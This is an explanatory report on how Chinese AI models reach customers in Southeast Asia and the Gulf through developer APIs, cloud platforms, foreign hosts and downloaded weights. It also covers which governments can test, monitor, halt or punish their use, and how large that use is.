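# Chinese AI models sold by API in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and which governments can oversee them

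## What API access is and what government oversight of a model means

Chinese AI companies sell access to their models over the internet to businesses in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write, translate, summarise or produce computer code on request. A firm in Jakarta or Dubai sends text to a server in another country and gets text back a few seconds later, without ever receiving the program itself.

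The model's maker, the company that signs the customer's contract, the server and the customer may be in three or four countries. That makes it hard to tell which government, if any, can check a model before it goes on sale, find out what people do with it, or have it switched off. Chinese models sold by API may lie outside the oversight of both the United States and China, depending on what the customer buys and what counts as oversight.

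### Weights, inference and the API

A finished model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs examples through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. DeepSeek V4, one of the biggest Chinese models, has 1.6 trillion parameters (the weights plus a few related numbers), according to The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference. It doesn't change the weights, but like training, it takes powerful chips. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who runs it.

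An application programming interface, or API, is the standard way for a customer's own software to send requests straight to the seller's servers, without anyone typing into a chat window. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places API access partway along a scale of openness. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come models that people can reach only through an app, then API access, then APIs that also let customers train the model further for their own needs. After that come open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. At the open end, the developer also releases the training data and code. Strictly speaking, only this last kind is open source, a distinction that *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) also draws, though many people call any downloadable model "open source".

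The step on that scale that matters most to a government is from API access to download. With an API, the weights stay on machines that the seller runs, so the seller can refuse a customer, watch for abuse and fix a fault for every user at once. It can do none of this after a download. Bengio and colleagues point out that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, can take a model down, which deters casual users. But copies already downloaded remain, and a determined user can train the safeguards out of them.

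Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights and also run a paid API. A customer who loses an API account with one of them can still download the model or look for another company that hosts a copy.

There are six main sellers. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model caused the chip maker Nvidia the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Alibaba, better known for online shopping, has made its latest Qwen models closed and sells them by subscription. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models. In the first half of 2025 it earned more in Southeast Asia than in any other region outside China, The Wire China reports. MiniMax has released its latest open model under a licence that gives it a share of the money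 from especially profitable uses. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao models and trains its newest ones partly in Southeast Asian data centres, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

### One request from Jakarta

Suppose a programmer in Jakarta is building a tool that answers questions from a shop's customers. She will probably choose a model by price. Christian Guntur Lebang of Lab45, a Jakarta think tank, told The Wire China that Indonesian developers rate Anthropic's Claude more highly but "will always pick the cheapest one". The programmer opens an account with Alibaba Cloud and gets an API key, a secret code that ties each request to her account. She picks Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba Cloud has offered from its Singapore region since May 2026.

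According to Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes*, her software sends the shopper's question to an address in Singapore, where Alibaba stores the request and then forwards it, encrypted, to the machines that do the inference. The answer travels back to Singapore, where Alibaba stores it too, and then to Jakarta.

The machines in the middle step may be outside Singapore. Alibaba separates the region, where it keeps the data, from the "service deployment scope", the area where it may process them. Under the "International" setting in a March 2026 version of its documentation, Alibaba Cloud received requests in Singapore and could process them anywhere except mainland China. It kept no lasting copy in the country where the chips were, and it made the customer responsible for ensuring that sending data across borders was legal. So the programmer may know where the record of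 her request is stored but not which country's chips produced the answer. Chinese companies also typically lease space in overseas data centres that non-Chinese firms own and operate, according to people whom The Irish Times describes as familiar with the practice.

Her legal position changes if she sends the same text to a different seller. Under Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026), her contract is with a Singapore company, Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte Ltd. Singapore law governs the contract, and disputes go to arbitration in Singapore. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Z.ai also generally runs the service from Singapore, and it promises business customers that it does not save the text they send or receive through the API, though it keeps other customer data for a time. A customer in Jakarta has no obvious way to check that promise.

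DeepSeek's API customers, by contrast, deal with companies in Hangzhou and Beijing under mainland Chinese law, and disputes they cannot settle by negotiation go to a court in Hangzhou. DeepSeek (2025) also commits in its platform terms to keeping records of suspected illegal activity and reporting it to the authorities. In a 2024 version of its privacy policy, DeepSeek told users that it stored their personal information on servers in China. A question from a shopper in Jakarta could therefore leave a stored copy in Singapore, a record in China, or no stored text.

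### Where a law can attach

That request involves at least six things that some government could regulate.

Different governments may have authority over the developer of a model sold by API, the company that signs the contract, the data centre and the chips. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers have their headquarters and much of their staff in China, so Beijing can give them orders wherever their customers are. The company that signs Z.ai's contracts has its registered address on Anson Road in Singapore and must obey Singapore's regulators. The data centre is subject to the law of the country where it stands. Its chips are often Nvidia's, and the United States claims some control over advanced American chips even after they have gone to a third country.

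A model's weights are a file. A government can forbid a company to send that file abroad, but the ban loses most of its effect once the company posts the file for anyone to download. A government can also regulate the customer, so Indonesia can tell a bank in Jakarta which models it may use, wherever the server is. But The Wire China reports that Indonesia currently has no clear, enforceable regulations on AI development.

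Several of these laws are export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Whether it needs a licence may depend on the item, the destination, the buyer or the buyer's purpose. These rules are easy to apply to a shipment of chips because the chips physically cross a border. They fit API access poorly because the customer uses a machine remotely and receives text, while the chips and the model's weights stay where they are.

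WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS has since made a large exception and now applies its rules when data centres anywhere rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with a Chinese parent. This covers a Chinese developer that rents computing power, but not a programmer in Jakarta who pays to use the developer's model through an API.

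### Four powers

Government oversight of a model on sale consists of four powers: to require tests before release, to see how people use the model, to order changes or a halt, and to punish breaches. A government can have some of these powers without the others, and it may be unable to use a power it has in law.

Running a test on a model gives a government much less oversight than being able to require one. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, and in July the US government's AI evaluators published an assessment of its capabilities, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The evaluators did not need Z.ai's consent, because anyone could download the model. But they could not have blocked the model's release, and the weights had already been public for weeks when they published their assessment.

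A government can see how a model is used only if someone keeps records and the government has a legal way to get them. Singapore could presumably order Z.ai's local company to hand over its records. Z.ai clearly expects such demands, because it promises to tell business customers about any binding one unless the law forbids it. But if Z.ai really saves no prompts, the authorities would get account details and very little about what anyone asked the model. They would find more at Alibaba's service in Singapore.

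An order to stop works well against an API, because one instruction to the seller can cut off every customer. In June 2026, for example, the United States used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to two new models. Such an order would not stop a copy of GLM-5.2 on a server in Kuala Lumpur. Someone would have to find that server, and the Malaysian government is much better placed to do so than the Chinese or US government.

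To punish a company, a government needs something within its reach, such as an office, a bank account or a licence that the company wants to keep. Indonesia can fine a firm in Jakarta, but it would find it much harder to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou with no assets in Indonesia, and might only be able to block the service.

Sellers also enforce some restrictions themselves, through their contracts. Under the *Terms of Use* of Z.ai, a Singapore company, customers confirm that they are not on the sanctions and export control lists of the United Nations, the United States, the European Union or China, and that they are not in Iran, North Korea, Cuba or certain Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. Z.ai may suspend anyone who, in its sole opinion, breaks the terms. This enforcement is weak, though, because it relies on the customer's own word.

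### The claim that neither government has oversight

The claim is easiest to support with a Chinese model that a Singapore company sells to an Indonesian customer and runs on rented machines outside China. No American developer is involved, so Washington has nobody to send a letter like the one Anthropic received. The National Law Review calls Chinese models "free of an American off switch" in this sense. Beijing appears content to leave this kind of sale alone. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) covers a post saying that China's draft export controls of October 2026 would not restrict API access, even where they restrict the underlying model. The post came from a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster, which is a good guide to official thinking but not the text of a law. The argument is strongest on the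 power to see how the model is used, because any stored prompts are on a server in Singapore, where neither an American nor a Chinese court order has direct force. It is stronger still for downloaded weights, because there may be no seller at all.

The developers have not left China, which counts against the claim. The same post reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process and the procedures for authorising use overseas, and Beijing could refuse such approvals. It could also press a parent company in China to get records from its affiliate in Singapore, even if a court there objected. It may not need to do so for DeepSeek's own API, because national security laws can force the company to hand over data on servers in China, as Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) explains. Washington has some influence, though less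 direct, over whether a Chinese developer can get the computing power to build its next model or serve its customers abroad. Under the rule on rented chips, some overseas data centres that already serve Chinese companies need US permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to Lin (2026), in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The rule does not let any American official read what the shopper in Jakarta asked, or require a safety test before the model goes on sale there.

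## The routes by which Chinese models reach foreign customers

How much a government can monitor or block the use of a Chinese model depends partly on where the customer gets it. A programmer in Jakarta can buy access from the Chinese developer, from a Chinese cloud company, or from a company outside China that hosts the model on its own machines. If the developer has published the weights, she can also download them and run the model herself. Moonshot's Kimi models are available in at least three of these four ways.

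Each route puts a different company in charge of the logs, the server's records of who sent which request and when.

| | Developer's own API | Chinese cloud platform | Non-Chinese host | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the contract | The developer or an affiliate (Hangzhou for DeepSeek, Singapore for Z.ai) | A company in the cloud group, often a Singapore one | The host, usually under its own terms | Nobody; a licence comes with the file |
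| Where the servers are | Wherever the developer runs the service | The cloud's regional data centres, though processing may happen in another country | The host's data centres | The customer's own or rented machines |
| Who can see the logs | The developer and its suppliers | The cloud company | The host, and the developer only if their contract allows it | The customer |
| Who can filter or cut off a user | The developer | The cloud company | The host | The customer, or the owner of any rented machines |
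| What remains if the developer withdraws | Nothing, unless another company has the weights | Nothing for a closed model; an open one can stay up | An open model can stay up; a closed one depends on the contract | A working copy, without updates |

### The developer's own API

DeepSeek and Z.ai sell similar services under very different contracts. DeepSeek's customers deal with one company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence, under the *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 29 April. The January 2025 version also listed a Beijing company and unnamed affiliates. Under the current terms, an Indonesian customer has no one outside China to complain to.

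DeepSeek still states in its February 2026 privacy policy that it keeps users' personal data in China. This covers the programmer's own details but not those of the shopper who types a question into her tool. DeepSeek treats the programmer as responsible for the shopper's data, so she has to explain how her tool handles it and get the shopper's consent or find another legal basis. Neither document specifies where DeepSeek keeps the shopper's question, though China seems most likely.

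Z.ai's customers contract with its Singapore company and accept a much longer list of banned uses. The *Terms of Use* prohibit military use, content for political campaigns, malicious code and harm to the "national interests of any country or jurisdiction". Countries' interests conflict, so no customer could fully comply with that last ban. Business customers also may not use the model for decision-making or for services that need a professional qualification. The examples given include health care, finance, education, employment and legal affairs. Read literally, this clause excludes much of what companies buy language models for, and it probably protects Z.ai from blame more than it restrains customers.

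DeepSeek's API terms mostly require customers to obey the law, export controls and the company's general rules of conduct. They also let customers use the model's answers to train other models, which Z.ai forbids.

Identity checks look light. Under its terms, Z.ai asks customers for accurate registration details and a working email address or phone number. DeepSeek reserves the right to ask for documents proving that a customer's money is lawful. Either company may know little more about a small foreign customer than an email address and a means of payment.

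DeepSeek and Z.ai can both cut a customer off quickly. DeepSeek may suspend or close an account without notice if it believes that the customer, or any of the customer's own users, may be breaking the terms or the law. One abusive user could therefore cause a customer to lose their whole service. Both companies disclaim liability for failures caused by government action, so a customer would get little back if a government were behind the interruption. DeepSeek also caps its liability at the customer's spending over the past 12 months, and Z.ai caps its own at six months' spending or $100, whichever is more.

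### The South Korean finding

These documents are the companies' own accounts of what they do, and outsiders have rarely been able to check them. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, was able to do so in 2025 for DeepSeek's chatbot app. According to GDN Online, new downloads of the app stopped in South Korea that February after DeepSeek acknowledged that it had neglected some of the country's data protection rules.

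In preliminary results announced on 24 April, the commission found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their permission (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). One of the four, the ByteDance-affiliated cloud provider Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, had received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps.

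DeepSeek replied that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and that DeepSeek needed the transfers to improve the app's interface and security. The commission answered that neither purpose required sending whole prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, two weeks before the announcement.

Besides omitting a transfer that was happening, DeepSeek's privacy policy told users that the company collected the patterns and rhythms of their typing. DeepSeek told the commission that it had never collected these from anyone and had added the clause prematurely, while it was still designing the service. These discrepancies are a good reason to treat the storage and deletion promises of any of these companies as claims rather than facts.

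DeepSeek afterwards let users refuse to have their text used for training, added age checks and removed the clause about typing. The commission recommended that it delete the prompts it had already transferred, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish its policy in Korean. Such a recommendation has the force of a legal order only if the company accepts it within ten days. DeepSeek accepted the recommendations in part, published a Korean policy and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The regulation database Digital Policy Alert lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025 in its entry *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*.

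Italy's regulator got much less from DeepSeek, which said that European data protection law did not apply to it and that it had taken its app out of the local stores. The regulator found that the website still worked in Italy and banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the ban was still in force a year later. Part of the difficulty was that no local company acted as an intermediary. Data went straight from European users to Chinese servers, according to *DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. DeepSeek appointed a representative in the European Union only in late May 2025.

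Christakis and Raj attribute the difference between DeepSeek's responses in Korea and Italy partly to the Korean commission's record of tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interest in each market. DeepSeek might respond to a regulator in Jakarta or Riyadh in either way. The regulator also couldn't use app stores to restrict access to the API, because business customers don't need them. Its easiest target would be the local company that had built DeepSeek into a product, since that company has promised DeepSeek to handle its users' data lawfully.

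### A Chinese cloud company's regional platform

Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance (through its BytePlus brand) sell cloud services abroad, and a customer who rents storage from one of them can add a language model to the same account. Alibaba released an international version of Model Studio, its platform for selling models, in May 2024, according to Hugging Face's *A Short Summary of Chinese AI Global Expansion* (2024). Alibaba also announced data centres in Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and elsewhere that month.

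*Chinese Cloud Firms Ride AI Wave to Fast Track Global Expansion* (Chen and Li, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 Alibaba had built new data centres in Thailand and Malaysia, and Huawei had opened cloud sites in the Philippines and Egypt. Tencent planned to spend $650 million on data centres in Saudi Arabia and Indonesia.

A host government can inspect a data centre on its territory and question the operator, but it can't do this with DeepSeek's own API. Requests sent to a local data centre may still be processed elsewhere, so a customer of Alibaba's Singapore region who needs everything to stay in one place also has to check where requests are processed.

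The customer's contract may be with yet another company in the group. Tencent Cloud sells its platform for building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, through Tencent Cloud International Pte. Ltd., a Singapore private company judging by its suffix (Tencent Cloud, 2025). For some other services, such as Tencent Marketing Cloud, the contracting company depends on the customer's region (Tencent Cloud, *Tencent Marketing Cloud Terms of Service*, 2025). Customers in Jakarta and Riyadh could therefore buy the same product from different Tencent companies, and a regulator would need to know which company was the seller before sending it an order.

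Local partners add another company to these routes. Executives quoted in Wu's *China's AI firms hit fragmented global rules as overseas expansion gathers pace* say that regulators in parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East frequently require Chinese AI companies to work with a domestic firm or keep data in the country. Tencent, for instance, teamed up with the Saudi telecom company Mobily in 2024. Governments can discipline such a partner more easily than a foreign cloud provider, because the partner has a local business to lose. The executives say that regulation has blocked few projects outright, but that each new country requires more legal work and often a different technical set-up.

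When Alibaba Cloud sells a Qwen model, the same group develops and hosts it, so Alibaba has about as much control as it would over any API of its own. If it withdrew one of its closed models, customers would have to switch models, because nobody else has the weights. A cloud provider that sells another developer's open model holds the customer's account and the logs, and it could keep the model running even if the developer objected, as long as the licence allowed that.

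### Hosts outside China

American cloud companies also offer Chinese models. Z.ai has made its models available on Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The cloud company may run the model itself and sell it as its own service, or list a service that the developer continues to run. The arrangement determines who sees the customer's prompts, but the customer may not notice from the bill which one applies.

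Databricks, an American data software company, offers Moonshot's Kimi models as a "first party offering", meaning it sells them as its own product. Nvidia's *kimi-k2.5* page offers a trial of an older Kimi model under the company's own service terms. A customer in Dubai who uses either one is dealing with an American company, and American authorities can demand records from that company or order it to stop. The claim that Chinese models lie outside both governments' oversight is therefore weakest for this route, at least with regard to American oversight.

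Databricks hosts Moonshot's Kimi models, and its terms protect Moonshot by forbidding customers to use Kimi to build competing models. But Databricks holds the customer accounts, so Moonshot would probably have to ask Databricks to act against a customer who broke the rule.

Moonshot is in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting its latest model, Kimi K3, and has asked for up to 30% of the revenue, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants*, which relays a Reuters report. The two sides have yet to settle who gets access to data and how to audit the number of tokens, the fragments of words that sellers count to measure use. These terms will determine what Moonshot learns about the people who use its model on an American cloud. Moonshot could learn from a token count how much customers use K3, but not what they ask.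 Broader access to data could give it much more information, and would also put that information within Beijing's reach.

The talks may not produce a deal. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* notes that the US Treasury Secretary has suggested blacklisting Moonshot. That could make it hard for an American cloud to pay the company. Beijing may also have a say, because its draft export controls would treat deploying a covered model abroad as an export.

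Hosts can also be small local companies. DMS Lab, a Vietnamese company, says in its *Terms of Service* (2026) that it sells API access to Qwen-family models running on Nvidia chips. Its customers do not sign with a Chinese or American company. The Vietnamese government can give DMS Lab orders, and Alibaba, which developed the models, may not know who the customers are.

### Downloaded weights

A business that downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on its own machines does not have to share data with DeepSeek or accept the terms of its online services, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a note for business users by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

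Kimi K3 is a good example of how access changes when an API-only model becomes available to download. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and at first offered it only on its own platform. Within 48 hours, demand had strained the company's computers, and it stopped taking new subscribers to protect the service for existing ones, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. The new customers it turned away had no other host to try. By 27 July the weights were public, and anyone with enough computing power could run K3 without dealing with Moonshot, as Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out.

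Most people do not have enough computing power to run the model. The download is 1.56 terabytes, far more than any single chip can hold in memory, so a small company would have to rent a group of machines. The owner of those machines could switch the model off by ending the rental, although it would not normally read the prompts. Smaller open models need much less hardware, and a business can run some of them in its own office without renting machines.

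Moonshot AI's licence for K3 mostly concerns money and attribution. It lets anyone use, change and sell copies of the model. A company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in any 12 months, counting its affiliates, must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Companies that use the model only internally are exempt from both conditions. The licence requires users to obey applicable law but doesn't list banned uses or name a court for disputes. It also doesn't let Moonshot take the model back from someone who keeps to the conditions.

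The K3 licence is still stricter than the K2 licence, under which very large commercial users only had to display the model's name, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models. Interconnected calls K3's $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot may have set it low on purpose, because big hosts have lawyers and reputations to protect and so are likely to negotiate. Moonshot has no comparable leverage over a bank that runs K3 on its own servers, or over a host that ignores the licence in a country where Moonshot is unlikely to sue.

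### Routers and resellers

A provider that runs its own API sees each request and can refuse it, which it cannot do when customers run a downloaded copy of the model. Z.ai, for example, reserves the right to review how customers use the service, question them, and restrict those who give no reasonable answer.

Middlemen weaken the provider's control even when nobody downloads the model. Suppose the programmer in Jakarta uses a router. This service gives her one account for many models and forwards each request to a company that hosts the model she wants. The host may see only the router's API key, which thousands of customers share. If one of them is gradually building malware, the host may be unable to tell that customer's requests from the others. The router may also spread the requests over several hosts, so each sees only part of the work.

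A host that notices something has poor options. It can refuse the single request, but the router may then send it to a competitor that runs the same open model. It can ask the router to identify the customer. Or it can cut off the router, which also cuts off the router's other customers and loses the host their income. Moonshot's licence does not address this, because it exempts the "mere relaying of requests to models hosted by others" from the rule on large sellers.

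The developers try to control downstream use by contract. DeepSeek requires its API customers to manage their own users' behaviour and to compensate it for losses those users cause. Z.ai requires customers to monitor for abuse, keep the logs required by law and disclose truthfully which models they use. It also forbids them to resell its products to people or countries under legal restrictions. But these terms bind only the company that agreed to them, so they reach later customers only if each reseller passes them on. Z.ai also promises not to save business customers' prompts, so it has few records to check when a complaint arrives late.

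A local reseller can make oversight easier for the host country. If an Indonesian company resells DeepSeek's API, Indonesia can demand records from a business with a local office instead of from DeepSeek in Hangzhou. But an order to that reseller would affect only its own customers, who could probably open an account with a foreign API router the same day.

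## How much Chinese models are used in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and why

There seems to be no reliable count of how many businesses in Southeast Asia or the Middle East use Chinese AI models. Most published figures cover the whole world, and each misses at least one way customers get a model. These figures suggest that Chinese models became the most popular open-weight models during 2025. The evidence for the two regions comes mainly from interviews, company announcements and a few large projects.

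### Downloads and derivative models

People usually measure the popularity of open-weight models by downloads. The Wire China reports that American models' share of downloads from platforms such as Hugging Face has fallen from 60% to 16% in four years. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the market for open models, found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026.

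The totals for individual companies are harder to trust. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads of its open models in six months, according to Fortune (2026), which compares this with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. But Alibaba's figure is its own and the other two come from Hugging Face, so they may not count the same thing. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives the 3 billion as an all-time total instead. Even an all-time total of 3 billion looks high, since *The ATOM Report* puts downloads of all Chinese open models at very roughly a billion by March 2026. Alibaba may be including downloads from websites other than Hugging Face.

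Even an accurate download total would not show how many people use a model. One company's servers may download the same file every time they restart, and another company may download a model once and serve a million people with it. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters make up 83% of all Hugging Face downloads to date, and no model released in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded, according to a secondhand summary, The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The totals are therefore very weak evidence of how much people use giant models such as DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3.

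The origin of a downloaded model is often unclear too. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads to models from individuals or scattered groups with no obvious home country. Some of these are probably repackaged Chinese models.

Derivative models, which developers make by further training someone else's published weights, are better evidence of real work. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen on its site in August 2026, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba's count is about twice as high. Both counts include abandoned experiments and exclude models that companies keep private.

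The most useful single-country study comes from South Korea, which is outside both regions. Rockbridge Network Korea, a think tank, examined 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. It found that 49.3% were based on Chinese models, up from 22% in 2025 and 1.2% in 2023 (The Korea Times, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, 2026). Nearly all of the Chinese-based models used Qwen. American models were the base for 35.9%, and Korean ones for 14.9%.

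The Tribune's *Chinese AI powers half of Koreas new models* reports that the same researchers found no Chinese chatbot among the ten most used AI apps in South Korea in July, and no reference to a Chinese model in about 1,900 public code repositories belonging to 36 large Korean companies. A regulator who checked only app rankings and public code would have missed the trend.

The Korean percentages are a poor guide to Indonesia or Saudi Arabia, because South Korea has several strong models of its own and many more developers who can retrain a model. Repeating the study in either country would give better figures.

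### API calls and revenue

Download counts don't include API use. The best public data on API calls comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes them to models. As of 11 October 2026, Chinese models had been used more than American ones there every week for 24 weeks, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026).

OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most businesses do, though, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model. A bank that buys a model through its existing Microsoft contract does not appear in the data, nor does a customer who deals directly with DeepSeek. The weekly ranking also covers the whole world rather than these two regions.

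A single test can change these figures substantially. In August 2026, Z.ai released its new GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Ox-Alpha. The model handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days and raised total traffic by over 20%, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Test models are often free, so some of the demand may have disappeared once Z.ai began charging. Developers who tried the model had no official confirmation that a Chinese company had made it, and a government monitoring Chinese services would have had no company name to search for.

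Company accounts should be more reliable, because auditors and stock exchanges scrutinize revenue. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports total revenue of $116.6 million for that half-year, of which $70.8 million (60.8%) came from outside mainland China. Overseas revenue had more than tripled from a year earlier, but its share of the total fell from 71.8% because sales in China grew even faster.

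MiniMax reports revenue only for "Chinese mainland" and "Rest of the World", so its figures don't show how much it earns in Southeast Asia or the Middle East. Over a third of its total revenue came from its own apps, such as the video generator Hailuo AI, rather than from businesses that use its models through an API.

Z.ai is the only developer with a published claim about Southeast Asia, which was its biggest market outside China in the first half of 2025. This is weak evidence of API sales in the region, because Z.ai earned only 15.2% of its revenue that half-year from its API and open platform, about $4 million worldwide. Most of the rest came from installing models on customers' own premises. A year later the API and open platform brought in 86.5% of a much larger total, or about $123 million, but there is no comparable figure for Southeast Asia's share of it. Reuters reporters Mo, Pan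 and Chen wrote in March 2026 that Z.ai was expanding in the region but that China remained its main market.

Revenue also understates the use of Chinese models. Developers earn little or nothing when someone downloads their weights, and very little per request when their prices are low. Much of the money goes to other companies. An investor told Yicai Global that Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs Chinese open models for large businesses, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. That is several times MiniMax's revenue, although Fireworks also hosts models from other countries.

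### Southeast Asia

Indonesia is the clearest case of customers choosing on price, as one programmer in Jakarta did. Local distribution also helps Chinese providers. *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, Lee's report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that the Indonesian technology company INDONET resells Alibaba Cloud and builds Alibaba's services into its own products. Indonesian businesses can therefore become Alibaba customers through a supplier they already know. This use is mostly through cloud services and APIs.

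In Malaysia, some companies want control of the model itself. Foong Chee Mun runs YTL AI Labs, part of a Malaysian infrastructure and utilities group that partnered with Nvidia in 2023. He told The Wire China that the creators of closed systems will always control them, whereas "open-source is something that you can control". This is a reason to use downloadable weights from any country, including the US, but not to buy access to a Chinese model by API.

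Tze Jin Shee of Entermind AI, a Malaysian consultancy, told The Wire China that size is one reason to choose a Chinese model. He wants the biggest model he can get and sees no Western open model that matches the Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 has about 50 times as many parameters as Google's open Gemma 4. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but developers who need a very large model they can modify have few American options.

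AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) reports that SEA-LION has replaced Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen as its base. The switch may be less complete than this suggests, since The Wire China describes AI Singapore as having trained models from Alibaba, Google and Meta. AI Singapore works with downloaded weights, not through Alibaba's API.

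Starting from someone else's weights also saves a lot of money. Singapore reportedly spent $52 million developing SEA-LION, about eight times what DeepSeek claimed to have spent on its model, according to Fulcrum's *China's Open-Source Revolution in Generative AI*. The comparison is loose, because DeepSeek's figure is the company's own claim and the two projects had different aims. But a small country would find it hard to justify training a large model from scratch if it can download a good one.

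Alteredverse, a Singapore start-up that makes virtual worlds, uses Anthropic's Claude Code to write software and Qwen for its characters. Its engineers think Qwen gives the characters more personality than Meta's open models do. The company runs Qwen on its own servers during testing and may move it to Alibaba Cloud for public products.

Alteredverse's chief executive, Alvin Yap, also gave The Wire China the closest thing to a usage figure for the region. He estimated that about half of Singapore's AI developers are testing both Chinese and Western models, while the other half use only Western ones. This is one executive's guess, and it covers only Singapore, which is unusually rich. If he is right, many developers there are trying Chinese models, but few have replaced American models with them.

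Data centres are another possible sign of demand. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent say they have 37 "availability zones", or separate groups of data centres, in Southeast Asia, compared with 30 for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. But not all of the Chinese companies' zones can run AI models, and a company may build capacity years before it finds customers.

### The Gulf

There is less evidence from the Middle East than from Southeast Asia, and it comes mostly from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where governments are paying for Arabic models. Although announcements of these projects are useful evidence of what governments want, they show very little about which models an ordinary business in Cairo or Dubai uses.

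The biggest example of a model built on a Chinese one is humain-m3, which Humain announced in September 2026. Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The model started from MiniMax's M3 and was trained further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text, according to HUMAIN (2026). It has 428 billion parameters and is a "mixture of experts", which costs less to run because it uses only part of the model for each piece of text. In Humain's own evaluation, it had the best average score of the leading models tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks.

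Humain first released humain-m3 as a research preview, before the model's safety training was finished, through Humain Node, its platform for selling access to models. It planned to publish the weights under MiniMax's licence in October, once that training was complete. Customers use the preview through an API, but the seller is a Saudi company that a Saudi regulator can easily oversee.

How much Humain contributed to the model is less clear. Global Times quotes a Chinese analyst who sees the project as a new stage for Chinese AI, in which foreign developers build their own models on a Chinese foundation instead of just buying API access. But according to Humain's announcement, Humain commissioned the model and MiniMax developed and delivered it. If MiniMax did most of the training, Humain may depend on it for the next version, even if Humain can run this one indefinitely without MiniMax's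 help.

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has promised to offer a 3-trillion-parameter open-weight model on Saudi infrastructure in December 2026, "without any control claim that leaves the country", according to Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*. He also claimed that it would cut costs and token use by 88% compared with models available abroad. The article does not name the model, but it may well be Chinese, since Chinese labs have released larger open models than American labs in almost every month of 2026.

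According to Gulf News' *UAE launches Jais 3, Arabic-native AI for speech, writing and agents*, the United Arab Emirates' latest Arabic models are all built on K2 Horizon, a family of fully open-source models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi. Jais 3 consists of six language models and a speech recognition model. The largest language model has 375 billion parameters, not far from the size of humain-m3. A Gulf government willing to spend enough therefore does not have to build on a Chinese model.

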